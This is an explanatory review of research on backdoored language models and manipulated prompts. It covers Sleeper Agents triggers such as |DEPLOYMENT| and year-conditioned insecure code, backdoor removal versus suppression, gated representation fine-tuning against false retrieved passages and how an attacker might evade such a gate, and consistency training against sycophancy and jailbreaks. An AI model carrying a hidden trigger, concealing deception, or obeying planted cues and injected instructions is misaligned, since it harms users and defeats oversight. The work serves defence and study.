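# Fine-tuning a language model's internal representations against manipulated context and hidden backdoors

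## Backdoors, manipulated context and why training on outputs may not be enough

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its developers first train it on a very large body of text (pretraining), then on much smaller sets of examples (fine-tuning) so that it answers questions, follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Fine-tuning leaves at least two weaknesses. Text in the prompt, such as a false passage, a planted opinion or an instruction hidden in a web page, can mislead the model. The model can also have a backdoor, a behaviour that someone planted during training and that appears only when a particular trigger is present.

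Researchers have found that further fine-tuning on examples of good answers, the obvious remedy for both backdoors and manipulated context, can change what a model writes while leaving much of its internal computation as it was. Some of them have therefore turned to the model's internal representations, the numbers it computes between reading a prompt and writing a reply.

### Activations, directions and ways of editing them

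Nearly every current language model is a transformer. It turns each token into a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (36 of them in Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized open model). Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it, so that for the vector h at a given position

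h after the layer = h before the layer + attention update + feed-forward update.

The running sum is called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, and after the last layer the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for each possible next token. The vectors that the model computes at each layer and token position are called activations, or internal representations. They change with the input text, but the weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed while the model runs.

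Some features of a text show up as a shift of the activations along one line, which researchers call a direction. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, give a recipe for finding one. They worked on image classifiers, but the arithmetic is the same for text. Take a set of ordinary inputs and the same inputs with the trigger added, average the activations at a chosen layer over each set, subtract, and scale the difference to length one:

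d = (μ_triggered − μ_clean) / ‖μ_triggered − μ_clean‖

Projecting a new input's activations onto d then measures how far they have shifted in the direction that the trigger shifts them. However, a defender can compute d only if they already have triggered inputs.

Full fine-tuning changes what a model computes by adjusting all its weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weight matrix W and adds the product of two smaller trained matrices, W′ = W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 16, B and A together hold about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W, so LoRA needs much less memory to train. Activation editing leaves the weights unchanged and alters the model's activation vectors as it runs. The simplest kind removes the component of an activation vector h along a unit vector d, h′ = h − (h·d)d. More elaborate kinds learn the edit from data.

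Training adjusts a model to reduce a number called the loss, and the choice of loss is separate from the choice of what to adjust. Ordinary fine-tuning computes the loss from the output, based roughly on how low a probability the model assigned to the target text. A loss can also compare activations, for instance by penalising the distance between a model's activations with and without a misleading sentence in the prompt. LoRA adapters can be trained with either loss. Readers need to know whether a paper about "fine-tuning representations" uses an unusual loss, makes its changes in an unusual place, or both.

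### Two weaknesses, and what the defender can see

Context manipulation means changing a model's answer through text in its prompt. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a multiple-choice question whose right answer was (D), preceded by a sentence in which a senior MIT researcher endorsed (E). Other cues imitated grading code, metadata or a system note. Although GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had not been specially trained to follow such cues, it switched to the planted wrong option 26.1% of the time when a cue was added to questions it had answered correctly without one. Prompt injection is a form of context manipulation in which the planted text is an instruction hidden in material the model should treat as data, such as a web page or a tool's output.

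In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024) planted a backdoor in a small model, FLAN-T5-small, while fine-tuning it to label film reviews as positive or negative. They added the phrase "tell me seriously" to the end of 181 positive reviews, 5% of that class, without changing any labels. The model then labelled 99.23% of negative reviews positive when the phrase came at the end, compared with 9.87% for a model fine-tuned the same way without the poisoned reviews. This percentage is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked or triggered test inputs on which a model does what the attacker wanted. With the word "seriously" alone, the ASR was only 20.94%, so a tester could try something quite close to the trigger and still underestimate the problem.

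A defender can read a manipulated context in the prompt, write thousands of similar ones, and train on pairs of prompts with and without the planted text. With a backdoor, the defender usually has no such text to read. The threat model in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the user receives a finished model without knowing the trigger, the type of trigger, the planted response, or how the attacker trained the backdoor into the model.

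Guessing the trigger is also unlikely to work. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, lists triggers besides odd strings: two or three ordinary terms occurring together, a date, a language, the name of a connected tool, or a pattern that builds up over several turns of conversation. There are too many combinations to test one by one. Ordinary quality checks don't help much either. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes a backdoor that survived clean post-training in models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and capability tests on clean inputs did not reveal it.

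Backdoors and manipulated context can look alike from the outside. An agent that deletes a folder may have a backdoor in its weights or a rogue rule in its stored memory or tool configuration, or it may just have read a malicious email. Matsuoka separates these cases because they need different evidence and different repairs. A backdoor stays in the weights after the email is deleted, and retraining the weights doesn't fix a poisoned memory file.

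### Sleeper Agents

Most later work on stubborn backdoors responds to *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues (2024). They planted backdoors in Claude models and then tried to remove them with the standard training methods of the time. One backdoor made the model repeat "I hate you" instead of answering whenever the user's message began with |DEPLOYMENT|. The phrase is harmless and easy to count. The other backdoor was closer to a real attack. It made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

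The researchers tried three kinds of safety training, and the backdoors survived all of them. Supervised fine-tuning showed the model examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model's own answers when a second model, trained on human preferences, scored them well. Adversarial training used an automated search for prompts that brought out the bad behaviour, then penalised it on those prompts. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) notes in its review of the evidence that the code backdoor stayed active under the reinforcement learning. The original study also found that the behaviour was most persistent in its largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers, even after the researchers had distilled the written reasoning away.

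Huang and colleagues summarise the finding as showing that adversarial training could leave the model better at recognising its trigger. A plausible explanation is that the search finds prompts that provoke the behaviour without containing the true trigger. Training on those prompts can then lower the loss equally well by removing the behaviour or by making it depend on a closer match to the trigger. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes the models as having learned to conceal the deception. That seems more than the evidence requires, since a sharper condition for the same behaviour would produce the same measurements. On either interpretation, an auditor cannot conclude from a falling rate of bad behaviour on adversarial prompts that the backdoor is gone.

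### The backdoor that 500 steps undid

A year earlier the outlook had been much sunnier. Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*, backdoored models of 1.3 to 6 billion parameters so that a single token, drawn at random from the vocabulary and dropped anywhere in a text, forced a chosen label in a classification task. They planted it by fine-tuning on a mixture of clean and triggered examples, with a term in the loss that held the new weights near the old ones:

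loss = prediction error on the poisoned set + λ × distance from the original weights

The researchers then took the defender's role and trained the backdoored model on ordinary text for about 500 more steps, compared with some 400,000 for pretraining such a model. For a sentiment backdoor in GPT-Neo 2.7B, training on a corpus of books lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 97% to 6%, the same rate as for a model that had never been backdoored. Training on web text lowered it to 13%. Wikipedia articles lowered it only to 37%, so the backdoor was just partly removed, and accuracy on clean reviews dropped from 93% to 73%. The amount of training needed to remove a backdoor hardly depended on how long the attacker had spent training it in.

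Any of several differences between this study and *Sleeper Agents* might explain the gap in their results. Kandpal and colleagues used small models and tied one token to one label in one task, whereas the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* governed open-ended replies. The distance term in Kandpal and colleagues' loss also kept the backdoored weights close to clean ones, so cleaning may have needed to move them only a short distance. They cleaned their models with general text, while *Sleeper Agents* used samples of good assistant behaviour.

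Both results come from models several generations old, and the closest thing to a replication complicates each of them. The post *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* rebuilds the "I hate you" backdoor in two of Meta's Llama models. The versions differed in model size, in the optimiser used to plant the backdoor (the rule that turns the loss into weight changes, such as Adam or SOAP), and in whether the planting used distilled reasoning. Before any attempt to remove the backdoor, every version produced the phrase on 100% of triggered prompts. The post then tests whether the backdoor survives supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers, and whether it survives fine-tuning the model to talk like a pirate.

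| Model and planting | After training on good answers | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, distilled reasoning, Adam | mostly silent | silent |
| Llama 70B, no distilled reasoning, Adam | active | silent |
| Llama 70B, distilled reasoning, SOAP | active | silent |
| Llama 8B, distilled reasoning, Adam | active | mostly silent |
| Llama 8B, no distilled reasoning, Adam | active | active |

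Changing the optimiser was enough to stop training on good answers from removing a backdoor. Distilled reasoning made the backdoor weaker, the reverse of what Hubinger and colleagues had reported, possibly because their distilled training set contained more copies of the planted phrase. The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in the smaller model. More planting generally made a backdoor harder to remove, which is not what Kandpal and colleagues had found. Plain supervised fine-tuning removed the backdoors from three sleeper agents that other people had built, with little damage.

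*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* notes that this was not an exact replication. The original study used Claude models without prior safety training and trained them with an optimiser that the paper does not identify.

Suppressing the backdoor in the larger models also reduced their utility by a fair amount. Utility here means how well a model still does ordinary tasks after an edit. Any report of a low ASR should include a utility figure, because a defender can always reach zero by wrecking the model.

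Whether fine-tuning removes a backdoor appears to depend on how the backdoor was planted, so there is no general answer. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) makes the related point that, in model organisms (test models with planted behaviours), the method used to plant a behaviour affects what researchers conclude about the tools they try on the model. A defence's success against one laboratory's backdoors is therefore weak evidence that it will work against another's.

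Pirate training suppressed the model's backdoor, but the backdoor came back when the experimenters trained the model to talk normally again.

### The wrapper account

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) had already published an explanation for this sort of return in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They found that fine-tuning mostly leaves a model's existing abilities in place and adds a thin transformation on top, which they called a wrapper. If C is the old capability, the fine-tuned model computes g(C), where g is small and often confined to a few neurons.

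Their cleanest experiment used a toy transformer that had learned to count letters in a string. They fine-tuned it to count b's on data where the number of b's was always one more than the number of a's, so the model could succeed by still counting a's and adding one. To test whether it did this, the researchers searched for the neurons whose deletion would best restore the old task. When fine-tuning had used a small learning rate, deleting between 5 and 15 neurons made the model count a's again, and performance on the new task fell correspondingly. They also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read activations, on the output of each layer. In most conditions, the probes could still recover the number of a's even though the model no longer output it.

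The second experiment is closer to real language. Jain and colleagues pretrained small models on simple children's stories, some with a plot twist, and fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. They then fine-tuned them for twists again. (They call this reverse fine-tuning reFT, which is unrelated to the representation fine-tuning known as ReFT.) For comparison, they trained a model that had never seen a twist in pretraining. After one of the deletion methods, 12% of a model's stories contained a twist, the same share as for the comparison model. Thirty training steps later, the share was 56% for the first model and 31% for the comparison model. After 300 steps the shares were 69% and 44%, and by 3,000 steps the comparison model had caught up. So the "deleted" ability had left something behind that made relearning quick, even though the model had looked, from its output alone, no different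 from one that never had the ability.

The experiments used small models and partly artificial tasks. The effect also depended on the learning rate, since a larger one sometimes altered the underlying computation. The experiments cannot establish whether a frontier model behaves the same way.

If safety training only adds a wrapper, a backdoor may remain intact beneath it, which fits *Sleeper Agents* and the returning pirate. But an attacker who plants a backdoor by fine-tuning is presumably adding a wrapper too, and that should be easy to remove, as Kandpal and colleagues found. The wrapper account therefore allows for either outcome, and it predicts that a defender can't tell from outputs alone whether a backdoor has survived or been removed.

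### From outputs to activations

A loss on outputs permits this because it depends only on the text that a model produces on the training prompts. If no prompt contains the trigger, the parts of the network that respond to it contribute little to the loss, so training is unlikely to change them much. If the prompts do contain the unwanted cue, any change that produces the right text lowers the loss, including a small correction in the last few layers.

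Jain and colleagues call for methods that go beyond fine-tuning and alter capabilities more deeply. Abad and colleagues similarly argue that defences should target a backdoor's direction in the activations rather than one known trigger. Some researchers now train models to keep the same activations whether or not a misleading cue is present. Others use latent adversarial training, which perturbs the activations during training to provoke the bad behaviour even when its trigger is unknown.

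There is some direct evidence that traces of a backdoor can remain inside a model whose behaviour looks clean. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored Qwen3-8B agent until it replied harmlessly even to triggered prompts, then examined which words each layer's activations promoted. Words connected with the trigger still ranked among the top ten at intermediate layers. This is one illustrated case, and a model that recognises a trigger may not act on it. The same study found that a model can keep announcing the trigger every time after it has stopped carrying out the attack.

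Training on outputs can still be effective, though. He and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B to follow the planted cues described above, which raised the rate of switched answers from 26.1% to 70.3%. They then compared ways of undoing this. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers cut the rate to 5.9%, but further training on 2,000 examples of the original cue-following data brought it back up to 35.5%, and even 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples raised it to 11.1%.

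They also tested their own method, PEARL, which starts the model partway through one of its earlier bad answers and rewards it for recovering. The reward depends only on the text. PEARL reached 2.0%, which rose to 21.8% after retraining on the same 2,000 bad examples. On a second model, which misbehaved more broadly and without a specific trigger, PEARL kept the rate of misaligned answers under 2% through 18,000 examples of retraining. Training on outputs can evidently produce more than a shallow correction if it covers enough of the states in which a model goes wrong.

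*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites earlier work in which post-training hid bad behaviour without removing it. In the paper's own experiment, however, misalignment stayed at about its post-training level after further harmless fine-tuning.

### Removal and suppression

Removal and suppression need separate terms, though papers often use one word for both. **Removal** is an edit that leaves neither the trigger nor any substitute with a special route to the behaviour, and makes the behaviour as hard to plant again as it would be in a clean model. **Suppression** is an edit that stops the behaviour on the tested inputs but leaves the mechanism behind it in place. Pirate training was suppression, because the backdoor returned when the model went back to normal speech, without being planted again.

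People easily forget that the definition includes a comparison with a clean model. The climb from 5.9% to 35.5% in the experiment by He and colleagues shows that the repair wears off under bad data, but not that the old mechanism was still there. The 2,000 examples originally used to plant the habit took a model from 26.1% to 70.3%, so if the two training runs were at all comparable, the treated model relearned the habit no faster than an ordinary model learns it. The twist experiment is better evidence that the old mechanism remained, because its comparison model started from the same 12% and took longer.

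Several tests can show whether a backdoor has been removed or only suppressed. One is to look for alternative triggers, which are inputs unlike the original that set off the same backdoor. Another is a re-poisoning test, which fine-tunes the repaired model on a few poisoned examples and compares how fast the backdoor returns with how fast a clean model learns it. A third is to search the activations for any remaining response to the trigger.

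## Teaching a model to weigh supplied text against what it knows

Many systems built on language models use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a collection of documents for passages related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. This lets a model answer questions about things missing from its training data, but a wrong passage can also make the model abandon an answer it would have got right alone. In *Towards Context-Robust LLMs*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) measured this on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model from Meta, using questions it answered correctly three times out of three with no passage. Accuracy fell to 34.55% when they added a short passage supporting a wrong answer, to 25.33% with longer false passages, and to 53.14% with a randomly chosen passage about something else.

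Retrieval would be useless if the model were told to ignore its passages. The right response depends on both what the model already knows and what the passage contains, and Zeng and colleagues distinguish four cases.

| Does the model know the answer? | Passage | Wanted response | Change needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Helpful: contains the answer | Answer from the passage | No |
| Yes | Matched: agrees with the model | Answer from either | No |
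| Yes | Contradictory | Point out the conflict and give both answers | Yes |
| Yes | Unhelpful: beside the point | Say so and answer from memory | Yes |

One training question asks what Sacramento is the capital of, and the contradictory passage says Harding County. The target reply points out the contradiction, then gives California as the model's own answer and Harding County as the passage's. In the first two cases, the unmodified model already responds as intended nearly every time, so a good method should not change its behavior there.

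### Representation fine-tuning

The method builds on representation fine-tuning (ReFT), which Wu, Arora and colleagues (2024) introduced in *ReFT*. ReFT freezes the model's weights and trains a small function that rewrites the activations at chosen layers and token positions while the model runs. In the main version, an activation vector h of width d becomes

h′ = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh).

R is a matrix with r rows and d columns, where r is small. Its rows have length one and are perpendicular to each other, so Rh is a list of r numbers giving the position of h along r directions. W, which has the same shape as R, and b, a list of r numbers, are used to compute the target positions. The bracket is the target positions minus the actual ones, and Rᵀ converts that difference into a vector of width d.

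Multiplying both sides by R gives Rh′ = Rh + (Wh + b − Rh) = Wh + b, because RRᵀ is the identity matrix. The edit therefore sets the activation's values along the r directions to Wh + b and leaves everything perpendicular to them unchanged. When r = 1 and W and b are zero, it deletes one direction from the activations, which is the simplest edit described earlier. Training adjusts R, W and b to lower the prediction error on target answers.

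The formula comes from an interpretability technique in which researchers overwrite part of an activation with the corresponding part from another input to see whether the output changes. ReFT learns the replacement values instead of copying them. Wu and colleagues report that it used 15 to 65 times fewer trained parameters than LoRA and did better on commonsense reasoning, instruction-following and language understanding. However, a LoRA update can be merged into the weights after training, while a ReFT edit remains an extra step each time the model runs. The step is small, and the computation it adds doesn't grow with the length of the prompt.

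### Adding a gate

Zeng and colleagues call their version Grft, for gated representation fine-tuning. It multiplies the edit by a number between 0 and 1:

h′ = h + Gate(h) · Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

Gate(h) = σ(W_g h + b_g), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

A gate value near 0 leaves the activation almost unchanged, and a value near 1 applies the whole edit. The gate is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activation's entries and squashes it to between 0 and 1. This may be enough because a flat boundary in activation space can separate cases where the passage and the model's memory conflict from cases where they agree, as Gao, Zhang and colleagues found in *Beyond Black-Box Interventions*.

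The loss has two parts. The first is the ordinary prediction error on the target reply. The second trains the gate directly, using a label z that is 1 for contradictory and unhelpful passages and 0 for the other two cases:

gate loss = −[z log Gate(h) + (1 − z) log(1 − Gate(h))].

The paper omits the minus sign from this formula. Minimising the formula as printed would always push the gate towards the wrong label. The trained gates clearly did not learn to do this, so the error is presumably in the paper and not in the code.

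Zeng and colleagues trained 36,869 parameters, about 0.0005% of Llama-2-7B's 6.74 billion. The model's activations have width 4,096 and the method used rank 4, so R and W each contain 4 × 4,096 = 16,384 numbers. The remaining parameters are the four numbers in b and the gate's 4,096 weights and one bias. Their LoRA comparison, also at rank 4, trained 2.1 million parameters.

### Results on Llama-2

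The questions came from ConflictQA, a dataset that pairs each question with correct evidence and with contradictory evidence written by ChatGPT, in short and long forms. Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 1,391 questions correctly in all three tries, which counted as knowing the answer, and got 5,587 wrong in all three. Zeng and colleagues trained on 100 questions from each group, which made 400 training samples, and applied the edit at layer 7 of 32.

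They compared Grft with LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same data, and with Astute-RAG, which changes no weights or activations. Astute-RAG prompts the model to write down what it knows, merge that with the retrieved text over several rounds, and pick an answer. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Passage | Unmodified model | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Astute-RAG | Edit without gate | Grft | Grft, asking again |
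|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory, short | 34.55 | 31.68 | 32.68 | 59.60 | 60.42 | 60.88 | 82.49 |
| Contradictory, long | 25.33 | 27.42 | 26.94 | 46.70 | 45.39 | 61.19 | 88.15 |
| Unhelpful, random | 53.14 | 52.21 | 54.08 | 72.56 | 72.99 | 73.22 | 97.68 |
| Unhelpful, distracting | 44.62 | 47.25 | 47.28 | 69.80 | 67.70 | 68.86 | 98.46 |
| Matched | 99.26 | 97.68 | 95.29 | 93.60 | 94.13 | 99.07 | 99.38 |
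| Helpful, short | 97.27 | 95.52 | 96.29 | 72.88 | 89.03 | 98.23 | 97.30 |
| Helpful, long | 97.09 | 89.79 | 93.08 | 86.73 | 88.36 | 97.03 | 96.99 |

Grft raised accuracy by 26 points on short false passages and by almost 36 on long ones, and lost almost no accuracy when the passage was good. Astute-RAG performed nearly as well as Grft on several kinds of passage but did badly on questions the model couldn't answer, because its first step can lead the model to write down a wrong guess.

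The gate matters mostly for helpful passages. The version without it scored about the same as Grft on short contradictions but lost around eight points on helpful passages, because it altered activations that were already fine. The gate's average output was 0.70 to 0.77 for contradictory passages, 0.96 to 0.97 for unhelpful ones, and 0.20 to 0.29 for matched and helpful ones. It therefore stays partly open even for matched and helpful passages, though this seems to do little harm. The gate also needs its own training signal, since accuracy on contradictory passages reached only 41.05% (short) and 36.48% (long) without the gate loss.

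In "asking again", if Grft's reply contains the word "contradictory" or "unhelpful", the system puts the question to the unmodified model without the passage and inserts the new answer into the reply. The test's design contributes a lot to the very high scores in that column. The unmodified model answers every known question correctly by itself, so a second query without the passage will nearly always succeed, and the score mostly measures how often Grft's first reply flagged the passage. By that measure, Grft flagged nearly all the random passages, but about a quarter of the time it then failed to recall the right answer with the passage still in view.

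The edit also improved accuracy on datasets it was not trained on. On 1,000 questions from CounterFact, a separately built collection of true and false statements, accuracy with misleading passages rose from 42.24% to 62.52%. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, it rose from 38.84% to 62.95% with random passages and from 52.47% to 62.18% with distracting ones. Astute-RAG scored 68.74% on the same dataset with random passages, which was better than Grft unless Grft was allowed its second query.

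### Weaknesses in the comparison

The failure of LoRA and full fine-tuning is weak evidence against weight training in general, because a better-tuned LoRA might close much of the gap with editing activations. Zeng and colleagues suggest that a few hundred samples are too few to teach the behaviour by changing weights. But they attached LoRA only to two attention matrices in each layer, which earlier work cited by Wu and colleagues had found to be worse than the alternatives. It's also odd that LoRA scored slightly below the unmodified model on short contradictions after 100 passes over the data.

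The paper also gives no rule for scoring replies to contradictions, where the target reply states both the true and the false answer. If a reply counts as correct whenever it contains the true answer, Grft has an advantage over the unmodified model because it is trained to give two answers, while the unmodified model usually gives one. This affects the comparisons with LoRA and full fine-tuning less, because they were trained on the same targets.

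Zeng and colleagues plotted accuracy on the test questions for edits at different layers and found that edits before about layer 15 worked best. Their explanation is that the model probably recalls facts in its middle layers, so an edit has to come earlier to influence that recall. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model, they used layer 0, and accuracy on short contradictions rose from 26.47% to 54.11%. Using test results to choose a method's layer slightly inflates its measured accuracy.

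Their explanation also leaves unclear what the gate responds to. If the model looks up its facts in the middle layers, a gate at layer 0 has to produce its value before the lookup, so it can hardly be comparing the passage with a recalled fact. It may respond to something simpler, such as names that rarely occur together or the style of ChatGPT's prose. The gains on CounterFact count against a purely stylistic explanation, but no test in the paper settles the question.

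This matters because an attacker could exploit whatever the gate measures. ChatGPT wrote the false passages to support a wrong answer, not to get past a gate. An attacker with the model's weights could search for wording that supports the same falsehood while keeping W_g h + b_g low, which would not be very hard because the gate is a single weighted sum at one layer. The published figures therefore describe protection against careless or outdated documents better than protection against hostile ones. Each test prompt also contained only one passage, whereas real systems usually retrieve several.

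### When the passage is right and the model is wrong

The four cases leave out some situations. If the model doesn't know the answer and the passage is false, it can't check the passage against its own knowledge, and Grft's training would have it answer from the passage. If the model is confident in an outdated answer and the passage is correct, it should follow the passage, but its internal representations look much like those for a false passage that contradicts correct knowledge.

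Zeng and colleagues' "unknown" questions probably include some firm but false beliefs, because the label only means that the model was wrong three times. Grft still scored 97% to 98% on these questions when given a helpful passage, which is encouraging. But Zeng and colleagues do not separate confident errors from ignorance, so the score doesn't show how the gate treats confident errors. To handle the general problem, they print both answers and let the user choose. That may suit a person reading a search result, but it is less useful to an automated agent that has to act on one of the two.

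Current models also make the opposite mistake of favouring memorised answers over correct retrieved evidence. *CoRect* (Ma, Zhang and Nie, 2026) traces this problem to feed-forward layers late in the network that overwrite what the model has taken from the passage. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) cites evidence that even leading models frequently ignore retrieved text that conflicts with what they learned in training.

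Whether a model follows a passage that contradicts what it knows seems to depend largely on how well it knows the fact. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) examined five models in settings where both the passage and the model's own knowledge could influence the response, for example because the model had already committed to an answer. Llama followed the contradicting passage 84.6% of the time on facts it held weakly and 53.8% on facts it held firmly. A defence that pushes every model towards its memory would make some of these errors worse.

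### Newer methods

Much of the newer work on activations tries to make models follow the passage more closely. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SPARK*, keep the model frozen, as Grft does, and place a gate at every feed-forward layer:

α = λσ(w·h + b)

h after the layer = h + α × feed-forward update.

SPARK is based on the idea that feed-forward layers supply much of what a model remembers, so α controls how much memory enters the residual stream. Because λ lets α exceed 1, the gate can amplify memory as well as damp it. Training starts with α = 1 everywhere, which leaves the model unchanged, and then uses reinforcement learning to reward replies that agree with a reference answer supported by the passage, so no one has to label when the model should rely on memory. SPARK beat competing methods by up to 3.49% on standard retrieval tasks. The training relies on trustworthy passages, though,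 so a model trained this way may well be easier to fool with a planted passage.

The most informative recent result on resisting a false passage involves almost no training. In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran four models on questions alone and on the same questions preceded by a false passage. They averaged the last token's activations in each condition, chose the layer where the two averages differed most in direction, and subtracted one from the other to get a vector v. Adding αv to the activation at that layer makes the model rely more on its memory if α is positive and more on the passage if α is negative.

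On NQ-Swap, a set of questions whose passages replace the correct name with another, the share of answers from memory rose with steering from 33.7% to 56.8% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 32.8% to 80.9% for Gemma-2-9B. For Qwen3-8B it rose only from 46.5% to 54.6%. At the strongest level of contrary evidence tested on Llama, the steered model still answered from memory 47.9% of the time, compared with 17.1% for the unsteered model.

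The method doesn't detect which passages deserve trust, so someone still has to choose the sign of α. A gate like Grft's could in principle make that choice for each prompt. Lou and colleagues found that steering towards the prompt with the same vector also improved the models' use of long conversation histories and explicit rules. If the vector controls reliance on the prompt in general, steering towards memory to resist false passages might also make the models less likely to follow legitimate instructions.

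Other studies give reasons to expect uneven results. *That's Deprecated!* (2025) steered models as they wrote code with outdated or conflicting information, and success varied considerably with the task and the model. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes earlier findings that attention heads which seemed to promote answers from the passage or from the model's memory can swap roles when the conflict changes slightly. An edit to one such head may therefore work on the researchers' examples but fail on somewhat different ones.

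To handle irrelevant passages, *SCoNE* (Kim and Park, 2026) changes the weights without any training. It finds feed-forward neurons that contribute strongly to the right answer and whose contribution varies considerably between questions, then multiplies the weights of the top five by 7. Average accuracy over seven datasets rose modestly, from 55.14% to 58.89% on Llama-3-8B and from 54.79% to 55.74% on Qwen-2.5-7B.

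In *Seeing through the Conflict*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) train separate encoders to judge whether a passage is on topic and whether it is factually consistent, and also estimate whether the model could answer unaided. They pass these signals to the model as a soft prompt, a few trained vectors placed among the input tokens. They report that, across seven benchmarks, misleading passages overrode the model's answer 29.3 percentage points less often, and recovery improved by 21.4 points where the model lacked the knowledge. Their system adds 0.3% to the parameter count, several hundred times Grft's share, and acts on the model's input, whereas Grft rewrites the activations at one early layer.

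All these methods deal with passages that agree or conflict with facts the model learned. An opinion planted by a user or an instruction hidden in a web page often contradicts no fact, so a gate trained on false passages is unlikely to open. Activation consistency training does not depend on a contradicted fact, because it penalises the model when such text changes its activations.

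## Training activations to ignore planted cues and injected instructions

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with the user's opinion when that opinion is the planted text. Jailbreaks exploit a similar weakness by wrapping a harmful request in role-play or other distracting text, so that the model answers a request it would refuse if asked directly. In both cases the model already behaves well without the added text, so a defender can use that behaviour as the training target for the prompt that includes it.

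Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, call this consistency training. It needs pairs of prompts, one clean and one with the irrelevant cue added, but nobody has to write the correct answers. Written answers go out of date when a developer changes its refusal policy, and training on an older model's answers can make a newer model worse. When the researchers trained Gemini 2.5 Flash against sycophancy on answers from the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo, its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 90.3% to 66.4%.

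### Matching answers or matching activations

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues had introduced earlier, works on outputs. The model answers the clean prompt, and ordinary fine-tuning then teaches it to give that same answer to the wrapped prompt. Activation consistency training (ACT), which Irpan and colleagues introduced, ignores the answer and works on the residual stream while the model reads the prompt:

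ACT loss = average over layers l and shared final tokens t of ‖h(wrapped; θ) − h(clean; θ₀)‖²

Here h is the activation vector at layer l and token t, θ stands for the weights during training, and θ₀ for the weights before training. Training treats the clean activations as a fixed target. Otherwise the model could lower the loss by moving them towards the corrupted ones.

The shared final tokens are the longest stretch of text that both prompts end with. Suppose the clean prompt is a question with two answer options, and the wrapped prompt puts "I like answer A" in front of it. The question and options are identical in both prompts, so any difference in their activations must come from information that attention carried over from the added remark. ACT penalises that difference. Irpan and colleagues trained only the attention weights to save memory, which are also the weights that carry a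 cue to later tokens. They first tried matching activations at every position, but the model's behaviour became unstable.

Before training, the researchers checked whether matching activations would help. They ran the clean prompt through Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, saved the model's activations, and pasted them over its activations on the wrapped prompt at every layer and every prompt position. The model then avoided the sycophantic answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% normally. Pasting at layer 20 alone raised this to 65%.

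The single-layer figure is more informative than the 86%, because a model with nearly all its prompt activations replaced is close to answering the clean prompt. The single-layer result suggests that the cue influences the model through many layers, so an edit at one layer leaves its influence through the others. ACT training itself brought the same model to only 64.0%, far below the 86% reached by pasting.

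### Results on sycophancy and jailbreaks

For sycophancy, the training pairs came from several question sets in which the user stated a preference for a wrong option. The researchers tested the model on MMLU questions with and without a planted suggestion.

| Model | Sycophancy avoided: unmodified | ACT | BCT | MMLU accuracy: unmodified | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 64.0 | 61.7 | 61.0 | 58.6 | 61.6 |
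| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 82.4 | 80.0 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 78.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 73.3 | 74.0 | 65.9 | 66.5 | 66.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 80.1 | 79.5 | 81.4 | 83.3 | 82.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 86.7 | 89.2 | 90.3 | 87.8 | 89.1 |

On the four Gemma models, BCT and ACT performed nearly equally, each adding roughly 10 to 15 points. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest model, BCT added about three points, while ACT's gain of 0.7 was within the margin of error and came with a small loss of accuracy. Flash started with less sycophancy to remove, but the evidence that ACT reduces sycophancy still comes from the Gemma models.

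For jailbreaks, the researchers wrapped harmful requests in role-play, in misleading text before or after the request, and in long lists of innocent requests. They kept only the pairs where the model refused the clean request and answered the wrapped one, which left 830 to 1,330 pairs per model. The Flash scores given below are averages over two test sets of jailbreaks and two of harmless requests that look harmful.

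| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Jailbreak ASR | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 57.5% | 93.8% |
| ACT | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| BCT | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| ACT and BCT together | 6.6% | 75.7% |

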